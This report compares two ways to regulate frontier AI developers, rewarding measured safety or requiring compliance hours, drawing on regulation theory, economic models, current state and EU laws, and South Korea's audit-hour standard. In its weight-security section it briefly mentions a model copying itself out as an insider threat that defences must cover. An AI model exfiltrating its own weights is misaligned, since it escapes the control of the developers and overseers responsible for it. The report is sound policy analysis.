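# Rewarding measured safety or requiring compliance hours: two ways to regulate frontier AI developers

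## What each kind of rule asks of a developer

Frontier AI regulation governs companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Policymakers call these companies frontier developers, and legislatures identify them by computing power and revenue. According to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026), California's law covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its stricter duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's.

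These laws address rare but very large harms. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks. All the American bills in the comparison cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control. Most also cover the loss of control over AI. The bills define a catastrophe by thresholds of about 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

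A government that wants developers to take more care can specify the work they must do. It can instead set a target and punish developers for missing it or reward them for reaching it. Or it can require each developer to write its own safety plan, then judge whether the plan is good enough.

### Work, results and plans

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) sort rules by whether the regulator steps in at the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's activity.

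An input rule requires a developer to do specified work, such as running a set of tests, writing a document or having an audit every twelve months, whatever the results. Most input rules operate at the acting stage, where Coglianese and Lazer place technology-based regulation, which names the equipment a firm must use or the steps it must follow. Required compliance hours are the simplest example. The regulator sets a minimum amount of working time for testing, training, inspection or audit, and a firm that puts in the time has complied. American meat inspection places a similar requirement on the government. Federal law keeps inspectors in meat plants continuously, where they look at and smell the carcasses, but these are poor ways to find microbes.

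An outcome rule sets the result a firm must achieve and lets the firm choose the method. For example, an employer may meet a limit on workers' exposure to a hazardous chemical with better ventilation, a different chemical or a sealed process. Coglianese and Lazer call this performance-based regulation. They expect it to cost less than prescribed technology wherever government can measure the result, because each firm looks for its own cheapest way to comply.

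Management-based regulation requires a firm to write, follow and review its own risk plan. In 1996, for example, the US Department of Agriculture began to require meat processors to list the hazards at every stage of production, choose the points where they could control each one, set a limit for each point, and record what they did when a reading went over the limit. The department does not approve these plans in advance, but its inspectors can read the plans and records and take their own samples. A firm violates the rule if its plan falls short of the requirements or if it ships contaminated food.

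Plans and input rules can be hard to tell apart, because both produce documents. If the inspector checks only whether the plan exists, the duty to write it is an input rule. It becomes management-based regulation when the inspector compares the plan with criteria for a good one, or compares the firm's conduct with the plan. Legislatures do not always require firms to follow their plans. In Massachusetts, heavy users of toxic chemicals must draw up plans for using less, and a state-authorised planner must certify each plan, but the firms do not have to carry them out.

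### Penalties and benefits

An outcome rule can penalize developers that miss a target or reward those that meet it. A penalty makes the target binding on every developer, so missing it breaks the law. If the rule offers only a benefit, a developer that misses the target, or never tries for it, has done nothing unlawful and stays under the ordinary rules. Some ordinary rules must therefore apply alongside the benefit, or developers that ignore it would have no duty.

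A regulator that imposes fines also has to find the failures itself, whereas a firm that wants a benefit has a reason to submit evidence, and to choose the most flattering evidence it has. The value of the benefit limits what it can achieve, because a developer will not spend $50 million to win an advantage worth $5 million, leaving aside reputation and customers. Penalties and benefits both depend on measurement. Coglianese and Lazer make this point about pollution taxes and tradable permits, which require the government to measure each firm's emissions before it can work out what the firm owes.

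A frontier AI developer with good results could receive four kinds of benefit. The regulator could audit it less often or less deeply, but would then have less information. An insurer could charge it a lower premium and give up some income. The treasury could pay it a grant or allow it a tax credit, at taxpayers' expense. Or the legislature could give it a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a firm that meets a stated standard. An early version of California's SB 813 proposed a bargain of this kind. People harmed by a model would then lose part of their claim against its developer.

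### One duty written four ways

Take the duty to keep model weights from theft. Weights are the numbers that determine how a neural network turns an input into an output. Whoever copies them has the model and can run it outside the developer's control. Nearly all the frameworks that CSIS compares require developers to protect them. A legislature could write the duty in any of these ways (the thirty days and the audit intervals are only illustrations):

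1. *Hours.* A developer shall carry out at least 2,000 hours of security testing a year on the systems that store its model weights.
2. *Pass mark.* Once a year, a team that the regulator appoints shall spend thirty days trying to copy the developer's model weights. If the team succeeds, the developer shall pay a fine.
3. *Plan.* A developer shall write, follow and review every year a plan for protecting its model weights.
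4. *Benefit.* A developer may ask for the thirty-day exercise. If the team fails to copy the weights, the developer needs an outside audit every second year instead of every year.

To enforce the hours rule, an inspector reads timesheets, contracts and invoices to check whether the hours are genuine, whether the work counts as security testing, and whether the testers worked on the right systems. Two thousand hours is roughly one full-time employee for a year (fifty weeks of forty hours) or twenty testers for two and a half weeks, and the rule treats the two alike. It also counts an hour of expert attack the same as an hour spent watching an automated scan, unless the drafters add skill requirements, which the inspector must then check as well. The inspector does not have to check whether someone could still steal the weights, so a developer can comply in full even if its testers find a serious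 hole in January and nobody fixes it until December.

The pass mark depends only on whether the team got the weights out. The inspector spends most of the effort checking the exercise itself: whether the team attacked the systems that hold the real weights, whether the developer tightened its security for those thirty days only, and whether the attackers were as capable as the thieves the legislature had in mind. The last is probably the hardest to settle. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how a developer can comply with the EU AI Act, already requires signatories to name the attackers they intend to keep out. Kodama and Chen report that the list must at least include outsiders who do not work for a state, and insiders, including a model that copies itself out. A team of hired hackers working from outside would not test the defences against insiders. Even a well-run exercise is evidence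 about only one team in one month, so it is a proxy for the outcome that matters, which is that nobody steals the weights.

An inspector can check up to three things about a plan: whether it covers the topics listed in the law, whether the developer follows it, and whether it is adequate to the threat. California's law provides for the first two checks. A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which is its plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights. A developer that departs from its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The third check requires an inspector who knows enough to judge whether a plan is too weak, and a statute that gives the inspector's opinion some force.

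The benefit requires every check that the pass mark requires, and a few more, because the developer now decides whether and when to sit the exercise. Suppose its defences would hold against three teams in ten. A single exercise gives it a 30% chance of earning the lighter audits. If it may try four times, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The regulator therefore has to limit the attempts or count the failures. It also has to decide how long a pass lasts, because the developer could move its weights to a new data centre the following week. A mistaken pass does more damage here than under the penalty, where the regulator only misses a fine, because the regulator then inspects the developer less often and is less likely to find the mistake.

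### Choosing among the forms

Coglianese and Lazer argue that if making and enforcing rules cost nothing, any form of rule would work, because government could write an endlessly detailed technology rule and revise it with every new development. In practice, government's resources are limited. Firms usually know better than officials how to reach a social goal, but they have little motive to spend money on it or to reveal what they know. The regulator therefore has to use the firms' knowledge without relying on their goodwill.

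Their test has two parts: how much it costs government to measure the outcome, or a proxy that tracks it closely, and how alike the regulated firms are. "Alike" means both that most firms operate in similar ways at a given moment and that their technology stays stable over time. In this report's terms, the combinations come out as follows.

| | Firms alike and technology stable | Firms differ or technology changes |
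|---|---|---|
| **Outcome cheap to measure** | Outcome rule or input rule | Outcome rule |
| **Outcome costly to measure** | Input rule | Management-based regulation |

Coglianese and Lazer count an outcome as measurable if government can calculate it accurately from inputs, as it can calculate carbon dioxide emissions without a detector in the chimney. By that standard, a rule requiring hours of security testing would in effect be an outcome rule if each hour cut the chance of weight theft by a known amount. But the effect of an hour cannot be calculated this way, because it depends on who does the testing and what the developer does about the findings.

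Safety is hard to measure in frontier AI. The most important outcome is the absence of a catastrophe, and a regulator learns very little from a year without one about how close any developer came. Regulators therefore have to rely on proxies such as attack exercises and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do, or of how well its safeguards hold). California's legislators seem to have accepted that they did not yet know enough to set targets. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which Ziosi wrote with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the state's law partly as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law leaves the design of risk management to the companies, which hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims.

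Frontier developers are fairly similar to one another at any given moment, but their technology changes quickly. There are few of them, they train the same broad kind of model, and they face the same threat of theft. They are certainly more alike than the businesses under the federal chemical-safety rule that Coglianese and Lazer describe, which range from pharmaceutical companies to public wastewater plants. If the technology were stable, a uniform input rule for weight security would be quite defensible. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the starting point for a technology that "changes faster than prescriptive rules can track". In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave a restricted release to Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own, according to CSIS. A security-testing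 schedule that officials had drawn up a year earlier, with human intruders in mind, could have been out of date by then.

Frontier AI falls in the management-based cell of the table because safety is costly to measure and the technology is unstable. Coglianese and Lazer warn that the gains from management-based rules are only potential, because a firm may write a good plan and then skip the expensive parts. The placement is also rough, since it describes the industry as a whole and individual duties can fall in other cells. For incident reporting, an input rule works well enough, because a deadline suits every developer and is slow to go out of date. Weight security is easier to measure than loss of control, because an attack team either steals the weights or fails to. Outcome-linked benefits look most plausible for duties of that sort. However, the test for choosing between rules gives no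 reason to prefer a benefit to a penalty, because both depend on the same measurement.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no binding federal statute on frontier AI safety. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, is still under revision. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. California, New York and Illinois have passed their own laws, all of which require developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).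 Illinois SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. In Europe, the AI Act binds developers above the EU's computing threshold, and the European Commission can enforce the Code of Practice from August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen. California may soon change its approach. An expert panel proposed mandatory independent testing, licensed auditors and state safety standards in November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Governor Gavin Newsom has since had a bill drafted and wants lawmakers to pass it before he leaves office, Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

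No frontier AI law appears to set a minimum number of hours for testing, training or audit. Where these laws specify hours, they are setting reporting deadlines, such as the 72-hour and 24-hour limits for safety incidents described in National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The closest existing requirements are for fixed intervals and documents. Illinois will require an annual audit, and New York an annual review of each framework. California asks large developers for a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to setting a minimum amount of time, as it recommends that evaluators have access to a model for at least twenty business days before its release. The recommendation covers the length of access rather than the amount of work, so a developer would meet it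 even if the evaluators worked on only two of the twenty days.

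## The case for rewards, and how grants and tax credits would work

Supporters of rewards start from the premise that developers know more than officials. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that governments have coped by requiring things like "human oversight" and leaving the definitions to private standards bodies, whose experts mostly work for the industry. Gillian Hadfield, an academic, was also affiliated with OpenAI, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic.

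Fixed rules also go out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of reasoning models, which get much of their ability from a later stage of training. Many earlier legal thresholds would not have covered these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. Developers also change their models' weights almost weekly, according to Ball, so a rule that treats a model as a finished product soon no longer fits it.

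A reward can also give developers a reason to exceed the minimum. A rule that requires 2,000 hours of security testing offers no benefit for doing more, but a grant or tax credit that grows with measured safety rewards each further improvement.

There is also a political argument for rewards. Arbel (2026), a law professor, points out in *Catalytic Regulation* that Washington sees AI as a race with China and resists anything that might slow American companies. Tax credits wouldn't slow them, so they could pass where mandates would fail. Arbel wrote this in April 2026, and the argument is a little less persuasive now that California is considering mandatory testing.

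### Private regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark propose that the government choose an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry would have to hire one. A private regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from its clients' vehicles, use machine learning to find driving that raises the risk of an accident, and require changes. Companies could switch regulators, so the regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. To stop them competing on leniency, the government would track the accident rate among each regulator's clients and could revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients did badly.

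Competition among private regulators is meant to attract investment in better methods of oversight, which Hadfield and Clark doubt the public sector would develop. A regulator that finds a cheaper way to limit accidents wins customers, who pay less for the same level of safety.

This design suits self-driving cars better than frontier models, because cars crash often enough for a government to compare one regulator's clients with another's. Frontier AI also has few companies. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail where only two or three companies build a type of AI, since each private regulator needs several clients and a real chance of losing them. If each regulator needed at least two clients, five developers could support at most two regulators. Hadfield and Clark also warn that governments may neglect oversight of private regulators, as happened with the credit rating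 agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

Ball adopts the idea of competing private bodies but would let developers choose whether to join. A government commission would license several certifiers, and each would publish technical standards for safety and security and audit its clients once a year. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Developers would be tempted to pick the most lenient certifier. To deter this, Ball proposes that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence for negligence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

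Ball prefers this to a single agency partly because lawyers, doctors, media companies and others whose work AI threatens could lobby one powerful regulator to hold the technology back. He also expects Congress to underfund an agency, as it has underfunded the bureau that enforces export controls on AI chips, even though both parties support those controls. But Ball's commission would also need money and technical staff to tell a negligent certifier from a good one.

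Under this proposal, a developer would at first earn its benefit by meeting a certifier's standards, which need not measure how safe its models are. Ball expects that lawmakers could later set numerical targets for the certifiers, such as the number of incidents that cause injury or property damage, once there is enough data on real harms. Such targets would suit fraud and common cyberattacks but would not help much with catastrophes, because data on those would exist only after they had happened.

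### Tax credits, purchasing and prestige

Arbel's "catalytic regulation" is a set of government incentives that work without penalties. One is a tax credit for safety research, modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for work on rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases over the following decades. Arbel argues that the companies already had plenty of money and that the credit changed which projects they spent it on. He thinks AI companies have a similar allocation problem. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, but the team received 1% to 2%.

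The drug precedent supports a safety research tax credit less than it seems to. The Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the approvals can't be attributed to the tax credit alone. A drug regulator could also check at the end whether a company had a treatment for a named disease, while a safety research credit has no such check. Because the credit rewards spending regardless of what it achieves, it is closer to required compliance hours than to a benefit tied to outcomes.

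Arbel's other incentives depend more on results. Customers would get a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for buying AI services that had passed a safety certification. Foreign developers would need the certification to get the same price advantage in the American market, much as Korean appliance makers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency incentives. Certified developers could also receive priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Arbel acknowledges that comprehensive certification criteria may not exist yet, so he would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

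Arbel also wants to use prestige, through a presidential medal for about three organisations a year and a public safety leaderboard. The precedent is the Baldrige Award for quality in American business, which carries no cash prize. An analysis commissioned by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs the award, estimated its benefits at about 820 times its costs. We can learn little from that figure about catastrophic risk, because a company that improves its products keeps much of the gain, whereas most of the benefit of averting a catastrophe goes to people outside the company. Arbel claims that nobody can reliably fake the achievement needed to top a leaderboard. But he also reports that scores on safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability, so a developer might climb the leaderboard just by building a more capable model.

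### Fines and subsidies in a model market

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) compares minimum standards, audits, fines and subsidies in a single mathematical model. In it, a provider, which could be a frontier developer, sells access to its AI model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency bears the loss. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

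The game has four steps. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the firms compete for customers.

Tsoy assumes that accidents add b/N^β to a firm's cost per unit of output. N is the effective amount of safety data behind the firm's chatbot, b is the size of the penalty for accidents, and β describes how quickly more data reduces them. Each extra unit of data costs the firm λ. The firm keeps buying data until the next unit would cost more than it saves. If the firms do some safety training of their own, this gives

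N = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)),

where A is the sensitivity of the firm's profit to its costs.

Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1. Then N is the square root of bA/λ. A fine that doubles b raises N by 41% and cuts the accident rate by 29%. A subsidy that pays half the cost of safety data halves λ and has the same effect on both. But the fine reduces profits and may discourage firms from using AI, while the subsidy raises profits at the taxpayer's expense.

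A minimum safety standard for the firms changes nothing if the market already exceeds it. A higher minimum makes them spend more, but they may give up on the technology if the minimum is too strict. Similarly, an audit that holds the provider to a minimum can push it out of the market.

Subsidising the provider raises overall safety only when its training is already so extensive that the firms add none. Otherwise, the firms cut their own safety training by as much as the provider's extra training contributes, so the subsidy saves them money without making the chatbots any safer. Tsoy does find another reason to support the provider. Its safety work benefits every firm, but it recovers only the share of that benefit it can win in bargaining, so it may do less than the industry as a whole would want. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they bargain one at a time. A subsidy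 could pay for the extra work, and the government could recover some of the money by taxing the companies that benefit.

Under the formula, a grant has an effect only if it pays for extra work. A subsidy works by lowering λ, the price of the next unit of safety. A fixed sum that the company receives whatever it does would leave λ unchanged, so it would not change the company's behavior.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, meaning the regulator can in effect observe how safe a model is and fines are large enough to stop cheating. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are identical and the penalty for accidents is fairly small. The analysis leaves out catastrophic risk and considers only lesser errors that decline smoothly as safety data grows. Nobody has shown such a curve for a model that escapes its developer's control. The symmetry between fines and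 subsidies probably also fails for catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what a developer could pay, whereas a subsidy takes effect before any damage occurs.

### A contest for the safer model

In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) model a reward designed to get developers to exceed a minimum safety score. They start with the case without a reward, where the regulator bans any model below that score and reaching it costs p. A developer that expects to earn more than p from releasing its model spends exactly p, since anything more is wasted, and one that expects to earn less doesn't release.

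They then add a prize. The regulator pairs the models that pass at random, and the safer one in each pair wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers do not get their money back. Each developer values the prize differently, and Bornstein and colleagues prove that its best spending is

p + vF(v) − ∫F(z)dz, with the integral running from 0 to v.

v is the prize's value to this developer, and F(v) is the chance that a rival values the prize less. In equilibrium, developers that value the prize more spend more, so F(v) is also the developer's chance of winning, and the middle term is its expected winnings. The integral is the part of those winnings that it keeps as profit, and it spends the rest on safety above the minimum.

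Bornstein and colleagues put all amounts on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose meeting the threshold costs 0.5, and a developer values release at 0.6 and the prize at 0.2. If values are spread evenly, as in their first special case, the developer has a 55% chance of winning the prize, so its expected winnings are 0.11. It spends half of that, about 0.055, on extra safety and keeps the rest. Its total spending is 0.555, or 11% above the minimum, and its expected profit rises from 0.10 to about 0.155. Because the prize raises expected profit, some developers that would have stayed out under the threshold alone now take part.

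Over a range of thresholds, Bornstein and colleagues calculate gains of roughly 20% in spending and 15% in participation. These figures come from the model's equations and do not describe any real developers. They also depend on a very large prize, which on average makes up a quarter of a developer's total value from taking part. For a developer that expects $3 billion from releasing a model, a figure the paper uses for Google, the prize would be worth $1 billion. Elsewhere, the paper's example of a prize is a $10,000 tax credit.

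The contest needs a safety score that the regulator can measure. Bornstein and colleagues assume that the developer and the regulator test on data of the same kind, so that their scores agree, and that a higher score always costs more. They check the second assumption on image classifiers that sort faces by gender. As the minority group's share of the training data rose from 5% to 50%, a measure of unequal error rates between racial groups fell from 22.6 to 9.4. This is reasonable evidence that better data can make a classifier fairer, but weak evidence that spending reliably prevents weight theft or the misuse of a model to build weapons. Bornstein and colleagues leave the protocol for checking developers' scores to future work, and suggest that audits and the threat of legal action could keep developers honest. If a developer can raise its score without making its model safer, the same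 equations predict that it will spend its money on raising the score rather than on safety.

The theorem also compares a threshold with a prize to a threshold without one. In both cases the regulator bans models that fail, so the theorem supports adding a reward to a mandatory rule, not replacing the rule. In a contest, a developer that shares a safety technique helps its rivals beat it, a drawback that the theorem's model leaves out.

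### How large the benefit must be

For a developer with annual revenue of $40 billion, a $50 million grant is roughly 0.1% of that revenue. It is hard to believe that the company would change a major release to get it.

Arbel answers that a credit only has to sway a research director deciding where to put the next team of engineers or cluster of chips, not compete with the whole budget. Tsoy's formula supports him, because it depends on the price of the next unit of safety. A 20% credit cuts the cost of additional safety research by 20%, however rich the company is.

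The cost of safety research includes the income a developer could have earned by using the same chips for something else, which weakens the effect of a tax credit. Suppose a cluster costs $100 million a year to run and could bring in $300 million from customers. If the developer gives it to safety researchers instead, a 20% credit on the running cost offsets only $20 million of the $300 million in lost sales. The credit could still tip close decisions, and a company that faces many of them might do noticeably more safety research. But it would not close a gap like the one between 20% of OpenAI's computing power and 1% or 2%.

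The table compares several benefits for the same $40 billion developer. The amounts are rough and the assumptions are only illustrations.

| Benefit | Assumption | Value in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grant | One award | $50 million |
| Research tax credit | 20% of $1 billion in safety research | $200 million |
| Release one month earlier | The new model brings in a tenth of revenue | About $330 million |
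| Customer tax credit | 10% of all sales | Up to $4 billion, shared with customers |

The customer credit is clearly large enough to matter, because it grows with sales. But it would cost the treasury up to $4 billion a year for one developer, and a developer with that much at stake would have a strong reason to get its certificate by any means available. Bornstein and colleagues suggest earlier release as a prize, modeled on the faster reviews that American regulators give to important drugs. This would cost the treasury nothing, but it is worth something only where the law makes developers wait, and it leaves less time to find faults before the public gets the model.

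The dollar value of preference in federal purchasing is harder to estimate. Arbel cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as a sign that government contracts matter even to leading developers, but gives no figure. The preference would probably matter most to a developer that depends on government work. For others, the reputation gained from a contract might be worth more than the sale. Legal protection could be worth more than everything in the table to a developer that fears a single enormous court judgment.

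### Spending under a new label

A company can also collect a research credit by renaming work it already does. The best-known evidence comes from *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, a 2021 paper by the economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu. It studied a Chinese programme that cut a firm's tax on profits from 25% to 15% if the firm spent a large enough share of its sales revenue on research. From 2008 the required share was 3% for large firms, 4% for medium-sized firms and 6% for small ones.

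Firms had a strong incentive to reach the 3% threshold. A large firm with sales of 300 million yuan, profits of 20 million and research spending of 2.5% of sales would need another 1.5 million yuan of research to reach it, and the lower tax rate would then save the firm 2 million. It could hire more researchers or reclassify 1.5 million yuan of office costs as research.

Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu used tax records to look for both responses. Many firms reported research spending just above the required share, and unusually few reported just below it. Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, and other expenses in that category dropped at the same thresholds, as they would if firms were relabelling them as research. From these patterns they estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research. The programme also produced some real research, and they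 estimated that doubling a firm's real research would raise its productivity by 9%.

Relabelling could be worse in AI safety, because the boundary between safety work and commercial work is less clear. Training a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do harm and also easier to sell. Tsoy counts this training as safety investment, and a developer could fairly claim a credit for work it would have done anyway. But the Chinese authorities had to deal with thousands of firms, while an auditor of frontier developers could read the project files of every company that applied.

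Arbel takes the problem seriously and says that he and a co-author have designed audits to address it. He also argues that developers already invest so heavily in capabilities that elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational. This answers only part of the objection, because a developer can collect the credit by relabelling some of its existing research as safety work, without diverting any money or devising an elaborate scheme.

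In the Chinese study's simulations, a tax cut for passing a threshold worked better than an ordinary research credit when relabelling was common. If that holds for AI, a government would do better to require a substantial programme of safety work and inspect it before paying anything than to offer a credit for every dollar labelled "safety".

### Research that no developer would buy alone

Grants make more sense for research that many developers can use. Suppose a method for detecting deception in models would cost $50 million to develop and be worth $15 million to each of five developers. No developer would pay for it alone, even though the five together would gain $75 million. Arbel describes the same problem, in which a company that publishes a safety breakthrough bears the cost and its competitors use the result for free. Companies sometimes give away safety advances anyway, as Volvo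 did with the three-point seat belt in 1959, but a government cannot count on this.

Developers could pool their money, but Ball notes that companies that share research directly risk an antitrust investigation, so they need an intermediary. He names the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already helps developers exchange safety information. A public funder could also act as an intermediary and pay for work that the forum's members would not fund.

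The objection about size is much weaker here, because the $50 million pays for the whole project. It doesn't have to be large enough to change the behaviour of a company with $40 billion in revenue. Relabelling is also easier to prevent, because the funder can choose a question that developers are neglecting, give the money to a university or an independent laboratory, pay in stages and require publication. Some projects will still fail, and some will help developers build more capable models as well as safer ones.

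With this kind of grant, the funder judges a research proposal and its results. It does not have to decide how safe any particular developer is, so the grant is not really a reward for measured safety. A government could therefore fund such work alongside required hours, safety plans or outcome-linked benefits, but it would still need another way to get developers to use the findings.

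## The case for required hours and checklists, and whether hours buy safety

The bluntest way to make developers do safety work is to require a set amount from each one. Supporters of such input rules can admit that hours are a poor measure of how safe a model is, because their case rests on what an inspector can prove.

An inspector with no training in machine learning can use timesheets and invoices to check most of a developer's claim that it did 2,000 hours of security testing. Checklist items, such as whether the developer hired an outside testing firm by the deadline, are similarly easy to check. But checking a claim that a model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon takes specialists, access to the model and a lot of time, and the inspector may still face better-paid specialists in court.

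### Why an easily enforced rule can beat a better one

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) argue in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* that restricting harmful conduct can be better than taxing it because a restriction can be easier to enforce. Economists usually recommend a tax, since it lets those who gain most from the conduct pay and carry on, but Glaeser and Shleifer say this advice ignores the cost of catching cheats. A government that wants less liquor sold on Sundays, for example, could tax Sunday sales or ban them. A shop could evade the tax by recording Sunday's sales as Saturday's, and an inspector would have to go through its books to prove it. To enforce a ban, the inspector only has to drive past the shop. Neighbours can also report a shop they see open, but they can't tell whether it paid its tax.

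In their model, an enforcer, who may be an official or a private complainant, gains A from a conviction. Proving a violation in court costs c, whether the rule is a ban or a tax. Uncovering tax evasion costs an additional K, while finding a breach of the ban costs nothing. The enforcer therefore pursues breaches of the ban if A > c, but tax evaders only if A > K + c. When A lies between c and K + c, the government can enforce a ban but not a tax.

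For example, suppose half the firms in an industry gain 10 from polluting, the other half gain 2, and each firm that pollutes does 7 of damage. A well-enforced tax of 7 drives out the second half and leaves society better off by an average of 1.5 per firm. A well-enforced ban closes the whole industry, for a net result of zero. If neither is enforced, every firm pollutes and society loses an average of 1 per firm. An enforced ban therefore gives up the first group's gains but is still better than an unenforced tax.

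An outcome rule for frontier AI is like the tax in this story, because K includes the cost of finding out how safe a model is. Required hours make K smaller. They also let outsiders help, since a contractor who knows that the testing team never existed can report it without understanding the model. A government could strengthen enforcement of the outcome rule by paying enforcers more for each conviction, but Glaeser and Shleifer point out that a larger A also encourages unfounded cases. Simple rules also let an enforcer's superiors check the enforcer's decisions cheaply.

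The analogy is weak in one respect, though. In most of Glaeser and Shleifer's examples, the conduct that the inspector can easily see is itself harmful, so closing a liquor shop stops its sales. With required hours, the inspector sees protective work whose effect nobody knows. Their remarks on bureaucracies are a closer match. Many organisations break jobs into tasks and judge employees on whether they completed them, which makes performance easier to verify but distorts the work when the tasks are crude. Glaeser and Shleifer also expect people to find ways around crude limits. When Mexico restricted its banks' foreign borrowing, for example, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts. The theory therefore explains why a government can enforce an hours rule, but it would take evidence to show whether the hours do any good.

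### A minimum that competition cannot erode

Developers also have a reason to want a common minimum for testing. A developer that spends an extra month testing while its rivals release their models will lose customers to them. By the rough estimate given earlier, the delay could cost a large developer about $330 million. Each company may prefer that everyone test for longer, yet cut its own testing because it can't rely on the others to do the same. If a law requires the extra month from all of them, none can gain a lead by skipping it. The law only partly protects them if foreign developers can sell to the same customers without meeting the requirement.

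An hours rule can leave testers free to choose their methods. Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024), in *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to set minimum amounts of time, funding and computing power for the outsiders who test a developer's models. As a rough guide to the time involved, they cited the six months of evaluation that OpenAI's GPT-4 went through before release. They also advised against prescribing rigid test methods, which can quickly become obsolete. Testers could then change their tools as needed, which partly addresses the complaint that fixed rules go out of date.

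AI policy proposals called for spending on safety before they called for hours of work on it. In 2024, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a large group of co-authors called on big technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A legislature could require a budget share, like a number of hours, without an agreed measure of safety. But this would give companies a reason to relabel other spending as safety work, as Chinese firms relabelled spending as research to qualify for a tax cut.

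Without a measure of safety, a legislature can't tell how much an hour of testing improves safety, so it doesn't know whether to require 500 hours or 5,000. It can copy current practice, add a margin and revise the figure later, which is roughly what South Korea did for company audits.

### More audit hours in South Korea

South Korea has probably come closest to a national experiment with required compliance hours. After an accounting fraud at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering came to light in 2015, the authorities concluded that auditors were spending too little time on audits. The legislature changed the law, and in 2019 the Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants published standard audit hours, which it describes as the time an auditor needs to do the job properly.

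*The effect of application of standard audit hour on audit quality* (Kim and Jeong, 2022) describes how the system works. The institute sorts companies into 11 groups by size, stock-market listing, complexity and the characteristics of the auditor. Each company's standard starts from a base figure for its size and industry, then rises or falls with factors such as subsidiaries, risky accounts or a first-year audit. A cap limited the first year's increase to 50% for the largest companies and 30% for the rest, and the standard could not fall below the previous year's actual hours. The smallest companies were exempt. If an auditor's hours fall far short of the standard, the authorities can choose the company's auditor themselves. The standard is formally a reference figure, but companies complain that they have to treat it as a minimum.

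The rule, or the reform around it, increased the hours spent on audits. Asia Economy's *Increase in Audit Hours and Fees, Quality Improvement* reports a Korean Accounting Association study which found that average hours per audit rose 34%, from about 1,527 in 2014–2018 to about 2,050 in 2019–2021. Average fees rose 65% over the same periods, so part of the increase in fees came from higher hourly rates.

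Better audits are harder to demonstrate, because nobody can observe the errors that an auditor missed. Researchers mostly rely on discretionary accruals, an estimate of how much of a company's reported profit depends on its managers' judgement, for example about when to record a sale. Large discretionary accruals in either direction suggest that managers are adjusting the figures. Kim and Jeong found that these accruals shrank after the standard took effect, and shrank more at companies where audit hours had risen more. A general improvement in Korean accounting would not by itself explain the second finding. The improvement was no larger where senior auditors did a bigger share of the work, which somewhat weakens the case for adding a seniority requirement to an hours rule.

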